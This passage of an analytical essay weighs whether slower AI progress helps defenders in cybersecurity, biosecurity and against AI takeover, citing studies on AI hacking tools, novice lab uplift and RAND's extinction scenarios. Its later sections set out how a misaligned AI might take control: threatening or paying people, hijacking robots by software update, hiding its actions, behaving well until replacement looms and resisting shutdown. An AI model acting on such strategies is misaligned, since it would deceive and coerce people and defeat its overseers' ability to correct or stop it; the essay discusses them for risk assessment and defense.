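| Changes them if defenders use the time | Defenders shape their own networks, can watch them, can add resources and can recover from attacks | Defenders share recurring weaknesses; they depend on the same connected systems |
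| Hardly changes them | Attack risks escalating a conflict; attackers lack legitimacy | One success is enough; attackers choose the target, the time and the goal |

In the first row, slower progress mostly helps defenders. Defenders outnumber attackers, which is an advantage as long as attackers are people, but copies of an AI could soon offset it. The FBI found that attackers using a free AI hacking kit called ARTEX sometimes went from picking a target to controlling its systems in under three hours. Bureaucracy and other parts of defense that move at human speed hurt defenders less when attackers improve slowly.

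The middle row contains most of what a determined defender could do with extra years, such as practicing how to restore its data. The defender would still have to do this work itself during a slowdown, and Lohn lists bureaucracy among the reasons the work may not happen.

Most of the attackers' advantages in the last row come from being free to choose, and attackers have that freedom whether AI improves over months or decades. These advantages matter less to a misaligned AI that has to control one particular system and can't move on to an easier one.

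### Companies that lag behind

Murphy and Stone argue that the debate over whether AI favors attack or defense mainly concerns "leading-edge" organizations, such as Google, which expect sophisticated attacks and can quickly adopt new defenses. Most companies are "trailing-edge". They run old software, have too few security staff and are slow to adopt well-known protections. In a British survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 40% of businesses used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and only 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

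According to Murphy and Stone, this neglect has done fairly little harm because there are far more vulnerable companies than people able to attack them. Until recently, most steps of an attack required a skilled person. Many people with the skills preferred a legal job in software, and some of the others feared prison. AI removes much of the need for skill. It might also remove some of the fear of prison, since investigators often identify attackers by human habits such as reusing their own code.

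Suppose an attack on a small company takes $5,000 of skilled labor, succeeds one time in ten, and brings in $20,000 when it does. The expected return is only $2,000, so a criminal has no financial reason to attempt it. If AI halves the cost of the labor every six months, the attack becomes profitable after about eight months, or after about sixteen if bottlenecks halve the pace of AI.

The company gains eight months, but its owner may not realize it, because he gets no warning that he is about to become worth attacking. Even an owner who acts may set too low a security standard. Murphy and Stone argue that AI will let attackers strike earlier than they can today, so trailing-edge companies will have to exceed the standard of today's best defenders. Slower progress would help because the standard they have to reach would rise more slowly.

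Defenders elsewhere can do some of this work for them. When Mozilla repairs Firefox and the browser updates itself, a dentist's office gets the repair even if it has no security policy. Glasswing can therefore protect many organizations that have never heard of it. It can't repair a program that a company wrote for itself twenty years ago, or install updates where somebody has switched them off.

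### Can repair catch up?

The best argument for slower progress is that repair crews need time between one generation of models and the next. Suppose each generation can find 10,000 serious flaws that earlier ones missed, and maintainers can repair 500 a month. If a new generation comes every 6 months, maintainers repair 3,000 flaws in the meantime and the backlog grows by 7,000. If bottlenecks stretch the interval to 24 months, maintainers repair 12,000, which takes care of the new flaws and 2,000 old ones. The backlog stops growing when

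months between generations = new flaws per generation ÷ repairs per month

which in this example is 20 months.

If better models also raised the repair rate to 2,000 a month, maintainers could repair 12,000 flaws in 6 months and wouldn't need the slowdown. Microsoft's monthly totals suggest that a rich company can increase its rate this much, but the open-source figures suggest that volunteers so far can't. The example leaves out flaws in new code, which AI is helping people write more of.

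Slower AI progress helps defenders more when they have early access to a capable model. Anthropic expected other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview soon, and its partners' head start lasts only until attackers can use such a model. If bottlenecks doubled that period, the partners would have twice as long to find flaws with the model they already had and repair them. This works only if the bottlenecks don't also slow repair and nobody steals or leaks the model.

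The opposing view is that existing models already help attackers move faster than owners can install repairs, so the speed at which new models arrive hardly matters. In August 2026 researchers used AI to build working attacks on two flaws in an office printing system within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, an attacker was hitting hundreds of organizations, probably with AI's help. If an attack is ready after one day and the typical owner installs the repair after 43, the owner is exposed for 42 days. An AI twice as fast would add only half a day. On this view, most of the harm AI can do by shortening the time needed to build an attack has already happened, and a slowdown now wouldn't undo it.

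Attackers can also keep using the tools they already have. The developer of ARTEX took it down in October after criminals had used it, but copies still circulate. The FBI found that attackers most often ran ARTEX with cheap Chinese models, so a shortage of chips for training the best models might not affect these attackers for years.

Existing models find flaws faster than the flaws are repaired, but it is much less clear that this has led to more damage. Pogorelec reports that Rapid7 had not yet seen the expected AI-driven surge in attacks. Google, however, found that disclosures of new flaws and attacks on them had nearly doubled between January and August. The number of flaws that attackers used before a repair existed rose more slowly, from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, though there were 22 in August alone. These numbers could mean that attackers are only beginning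 to use AI's capabilities, or that most of them were never limited by the difficulty of finding flaws.

Today's attack tools also have a weakness that better models may remove. Help Net Security quotes Google's assessment that they "trade stealth for velocity," meaning they work fast but leave traces that make them easier to catch. Google expects later tools to be quieter and to need less human help. Slower progress would prolong the period when attacks are easier to detect, which would help only organizations that monitor their networks.

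So slower AI progress would probably help defenders who are already working through a backlog, provided that it slowed the arrival of new flaws more than it slowed their repairs. It would help least with machines that nobody repairs. In October 2026, cyberattacks disabled refrigeration systems in French supermarkets. Danfoss, which makes the controllers, said that most of the systems that failed were older models that it no longer updated. Owners of those models will have to buy and install new equipment, however slowly AI improves.

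## Physical limits on attack, protection and takeover

Most protection outside software depends on factories and skilled people, and so do many attacks. For example, a supermarket that needs a new refrigeration controller has to wait for a factory to make it and a technician to install it. A shortage of factories or skilled people can hold back the attacker or the defender, depending on whether the attacker wants to cause damage, take control or survive without people.

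### Beginners in the laboratory

Fears about AI and biological weapons grew when models began to outscore specialists on written tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a researcher's post for METR (2026). Written tests don't measure the ability to keep cells alive, so the researcher helped run a laboratory trial.

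*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an eight-week experiment in the summer of 2025. In it, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked without teachers in a fully equipped laboratory. Their tasks together modeled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. About half the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The rest had only the internet.

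Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to reveal much, so the researchers later pooled the results of all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. It suggested that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it, though a gain is more likely than a loss. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

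AI helps beginners much more when the work is done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks where a comparison was possible. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so we can't subtract one result from the other, but together they suggest that manual skill and experience hold beginners back after AI has supplied much of the knowledge.

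The trial can't show that AI gives no help. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the people with AI and 12% of the others to succeed, so the work was harder than they expected. The models date from mid-2025, and later ones may give better instructions or recognize mistakes in a photograph. The trial also didn't test what a trained biologist could do with AI, or what AI could do with automated laboratory equipment. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

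In other ways, the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. It gave participants a laboratory and materials, while an attacker would have to obtain everything without attracting attention. Participants also practiced separate tasks instead of carrying out one project from start to finish.

If equipment and manual skill limit attackers, improvements in AI models add less to the danger than written tests suggest. A shortage of the chips used to train AI would also protect people less than one might hope, because attackers with a model that can already explain the work would still need someone able to do it. Slower progress in laboratory automation would probably protect people more.

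### Once something is spreading

Physical scarcity hinders a biological attacker only until the attack begins. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out that biological agents, unlike other weapons of mass destruction, can copy themselves, so a small release can become a worldwide disaster. The attacker doesn't have to make those copies, whereas someone has to make and deliver every dose of vaccine, as in Chan and colleagues' comparison.

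Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage in biology because developing a cure takes longer than creating and releasing a new threat, and many existing viruses still have no cure. One naturally occurring example is Bundibugyo ebolavirus, which caused an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026 and had no approved vaccine, according to allAfrica's *Strengthening Africa's Outbreak-Ready Evidence Generation Capabilities* (2026).

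The Covid-19 vaccines are the best-known case of defenders moving quickly. Eurasia Review's *New 100-Day Goal Set For Faster, Equitable Pandemic Response* reports that 326 days passed between the release of the virus's genome and the first emergency authorization of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, wants to cut this to 100 days. Modelers estimate that meeting that target for Covid-19 would have saved more than 8 million lives, according to allAfrica's *CEPI Launches Global Plan to Secure the Future*.

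If an outbreak started with 100 cases and doubled every two weeks, it would reach about 14,000 cases after 100 days, and those further 226 days would bring it to about a billion. Real outbreaks don't grow this steadily, because people stay at home and survivors become immune, but every early delay still leads to many more cases later.

After a vaccine is authorized, making enough doses for everyone takes more time. If factories can make 20 million doses a day, one dose for each of the world's 8 billion people takes 400 days. Halving a development time of 100 days would save 50 days, while doubling the number of factories would save 200. AI can probably do more to speed up development than manufacturing, at least until it can build factories. Access to vaccines was also unequal during Covid-19, which Richard Hatchett, who leads CEPI, blamed partly on a lack of manufacturing and partly on where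 the factories were.

CEPI's next program, due to start in 2027, aims to secure access to regional factories that can produce one to two billion doses. At one dose per person, that would cover at most a quarter of the world's population, though other manufacturers would supply more. CEPI is also paying to keep trial sites in West Africa staffed and equipped between outbreaks, so that researchers can begin testing a vaccine without first hiring nurses and setting up a clinic. A better AI model would not shorten this step, because it depends on people and buildings.

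People can protect themselves from a virus by avoiding one another. Unlike making vaccines, which is expensive, this requires no factory, but people can't do it for long without food, power and medical care. A virus that copies itself also has a disadvantage for many attackers, because they can't control where it spreads. A terrorist may infect his own supporters, and an AI that still needs engineers to run its power stations may lose those engineers to the disease.

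### Protection made in advance

Defenders can make masks and air filters before a particular disease appears, because these work against many airborne diseases, including ones that nobody has seen. The cleaner air that Buterin recommends is a defense of this kind. Workers can install filters for years before an attack, at whatever pace factories allow, so that the filters are already running when the attack begins.

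Such protection can help without stopping a disease completely, because small changes in the disease's growth rate also compound. If better air and masks lengthened the doubling time in the earlier example from two weeks to four, there would be about 320,000 cases after 326 days instead of a billion. Earlier warning helps too. If cases double every two weeks, officials who notice an outbreak four weeks sooner face a quarter as many. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a series of exercises about crises involving advanced AI, proposes better biological surveillance and early warning, among other capabilities.

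These measures are a good reason to want more time before AI makes biological attacks easier, but extra time isn't enough if factories are the bottleneck. Consider a government that wants 100 million respirators for nurses, drivers, power workers and others who can't stay at home. If each lasts ten years in storage and factories make 10 million a year, the stockpile is complete after ten years, and from then on the factories only replace what expires. Suppose a shortage cuts production to a third. The stockpile then levels off at about 33 million, because respirators expire as fast as new ones arrive. In general, for goods that expire:

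largest stockpile = yearly production × years each item lasts

In this example, the slowdown leaves the country permanently short of respirators, even if it waits another twenty years. Longer-lasting equipment or a filter that a technician can clean and reuse would help. If the bottleneck is instead AI research and the factories keep running normally, the government gets its full ten years, and perhaps several more, before it needs the respirators.

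Governments might not use those years. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, said in 2023 that sixteen earlier reports and commissions had made recommendations on pandemics, and that most had not been acted on. In 2025 the United States canceled more than $700 million in funding for Moderna's bird flu vaccine, according to TimesLIVE's *Vaccines are a national security issue, says global health official* (2026). No physical bottleneck forced the cancellation. CEPI then provided $54.3 million for late-stage development, less than a twelfth of the canceled amount.

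Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in late 2026 with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The second task takes advantage of the attacker's need to obtain materials before a release, since suppliers can check who is buying them. RAND, an American research organization, recommends combining such checks with other safeguards because no single safeguard is enough.

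In biology, physical bottlenecks therefore favor defenders only until an attack begins. Scarce equipment and skills slow attackers down, which gives defenders more time to prepare, but scarce factories slow the response if an attack gets through.

### RAND's attempt to describe human extinction

Killing large numbers of people is a different goal from killing everyone. Thorstad asks for a detailed path from an AI's abilities to a catastrophe, and RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, tried to supply one. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill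 everyone, not whether it would try.

RAND researchers examined whether AI could wipe out humanity through nuclear war, disease or deliberate heating of the climate. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes their findings on each.

| Means | Could it kill everyone? | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | The team found no plausible way | People are too numerous and too spread out |
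| Disease | The team could not rule it out | Some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them |
| Greenhouse gases far stronger than carbon dioxide | Yes, in sufficient quantity | Somebody would have to make enormous amounts without others noticing or stopping it |

The world has more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. The team concluded that firing all of them would be cataclysmic but would probably leave survivors, because there aren't enough to make all the world's farmland radioactive. Extinction from disease is harder to rule out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. But the team thought that a combination of diseases might come close to killing everyone it reached.

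The climate scenario depends most on industry. It would take a few hundred million tons of gas, which is less than the weight of plastic produced each year but still requires chemical plants, raw materials and time. The study calls this "a true extinction threat" and a potential refutation of the team's hypothesis, though it also says that AI's part in causing it is unclear. A bottleneck in chemical manufacturing would slow an attacker and give inspectors more time to notice.

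In all three scenarios, the team found that an AI would need four things: the goal of causing human extinction, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without people. It would need the last because some people would survive the initial attack, and it would have to keep killing after society had collapsed. A shortage of factories or robots makes it harder for an AI to control physical systems and keep running without people, but does little to stop it from having a bad goal or persuading people to help.

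The team's findings are less reassuring than Vermeer's article, which emphasizes how difficult extinction would be. The team found one scenario that it could not rule out and another that might refute its hypothesis. It also considered only three known means of causing extinction, and a more capable AI might find others. The team acknowledges that an attacker might combine several means, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to later disasters.

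Extinction is also a much higher threshold than the catastrophes that worry most writers on AI. An attack that killed 99% of humanity would count as a failure in this study, as would one that killed hardly anyone but put an AI permanently in charge. Conquerors seldom have to kill most of a population. The Netherlands, for example, surrendered to Germany in May 1940 shortly after the bombing of a single city. Evidence that humanity would be hard to exterminate is therefore only weak evidence that an AI would find it hard to take control.

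The measures Vermeer recommends don't depend on settling these questions. Fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better monitoring for new diseases would also protect people from human attackers, and none requires understanding an AI's goals. These measures take years to negotiate and carry out, so slower AI progress would help if governments used the time.

### What an AI needs in order to outlast people

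An AI that wanted to outlive humanity would have to keep its computers running. That takes power stations, fuel or solar panels, and a maintained grid. Cooling systems leak and chips fail, so the AI would also need spare parts, the factories that make them, and the mines and chemical plants that supply those factories. People do most of this work now. According to the study, if a pandemic killed enough of them, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down."

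Hendrycks and colleagues describe an AI that hacks robots and uses them to release biological weapons. Once resistance is gone, it rebuilds industry under its own control, which may take much longer than a human lifetime. In the meantime, the AI has to run on whatever still works. They mention in the same paper that damaged transformers on the electricity grid can take years to replace, and that is with human industry intact.

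How long the AI could last depends on how fast its chips fail and how soon it can make new ones. If half of its remaining chips failed every five years and it needed at least a hundredth of the original number to keep working, it would have about 33 years to start making replacements. It would survive if it could rebuild a chip industry in 15 years. If physical bottlenecks tripled that to 45, it would stop working about 12 years before it could make new chips. Losing power could stop it much sooner. But an AI that could run on very few chips, kept most of its spares switched off and had its own solar panels might last far longer than 33 years.

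A careful AI would build machines to replace human workers before getting rid of them. How long this would take depends on how fast machines can make more machines. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. In an interview for Forethought, a research organization, Binder explains that economists' tables of how much each industry buys from every other, such as the steel and electricity used to make machinery, can be used to estimate how fast an economy could reproduce itself if labor were free. He gets roughly annual doubling even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation, and he doesn't think scarce raw materials would be a hard barrier.

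At that rate, going from a million robots to a billion would take ten years, because it requires ten doublings. Robot production has recently doubled about every three years on average, according to Epoch AI. If the number of robots grew at that pace instead, the same increase would take thirty years.

Production of humanoid robots is growing much faster than the average. Factories made about 16,000 of them in 2025, and production was doubling every six months. But Epoch AI finds that the supply of one component, a high-precision gear mechanism, currently limits production to about 500,000 a year. At that rate of growth, manufacturers would reach the limit in about two and a half years. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand, so it is more likely to slow growth than to stop it. Other parts may then become scarce, and an AI trying to do without people would have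 to overcome every such shortage.

Binder's estimate is also for an economy that is already fully automated and in working order. It doesn't include the time people and AI would need to reach full automation, which requires robots good enough to repair a sewer or install a transformer. And it doesn't apply to an AI that wrecked the economy first and was left with factories that had no power or suppliers.

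Physics would allow far faster growth than one doubling a year. Some bacteria can copy themselves in under an hour when they have enough nutrients. If an AI learned to build machines that reproduced as easily, it would no longer need much of human industry, and gear mechanisms would not delay it. But it would first have to invent such machines, which could take a long time if ideas are as hard to find as Thorstad argues.

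Physical bottlenecks are a greater obstacle for an AI that wants to outlast humanity than for its opponents, because the AI needs an industrial system that runs without people. Its opponents can use the existing one, which relies on human workers. A shortage of robots also slows defenders as they install air filters and build vaccine factories, but people can do those jobs in the meantime.

### Using human labor and existing industry

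An AI may not need to replace people if it can get them to work for it. It could keep power stations running by paying engineers, persuading officials or threatening a company's owners. Such a takeover could happen without robot factories or any further physical progress, so slow industrial progress is weak protection against an AI whose goal is control.

A misaligned AI may also be able to use machines that people have already bought. RAND warns that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. If so, a bottleneck in making robots would help only while there were few of them. As households and warehouses bought more, the AI would have more to take over. Owners could reduce this danger by securing the update system or fitting a switch that software can't override. Unprotected robots are easier to fix when there are thousands of them than when there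 are millions.

People who work for an AI can quit, cut the power, refuse to deliver parts or tell a journalist what they have seen. The AI has to keep them ignorant, frightened or satisfied for as long as it needs them, and slow industrial growth makes that period longer. If the chance of exposure were 5% a year, the cumulative chance would be about 40% over ten years and 79% over thirty. The longer period gives people an advantage if they recognize what they have found and can still act on it.

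Switching AI systems off may become difficult even without any secrecy. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how companies and armies might hand over more and more decisions to AI because rivals that did so would outperform them. After some years, nobody could switch the systems off without cutting off their own food, money or defense. The AI would still depend on people to maintain its machines, but people would depend on it too, so a shutdown would harm both.

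Binder also argues that competition makes it hard for anyone to choose slow growth. If he is right, companies and governments will try to automate industry as quickly as they can. A misaligned AI would then not have to hide or pay for a robot program of its own. It could behave well and wait while people built the automated industry that would let it operate without them. Physical bottlenecks would lengthen the wait, which matters little to an AI that expects to stay in use but may matter a great deal to one whose developers are about to replace it.

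The abilities AI would need to work through people are mostly not physical. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgment that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, according to Axios, AI would have to get much better at planning independently over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Scarce chips or slow research could delay most of these abilities, but a shortage of robots, gear mechanisms or chemical plants would hardly affect them. AI could therefore become able to manage human workers long before it could do without them.
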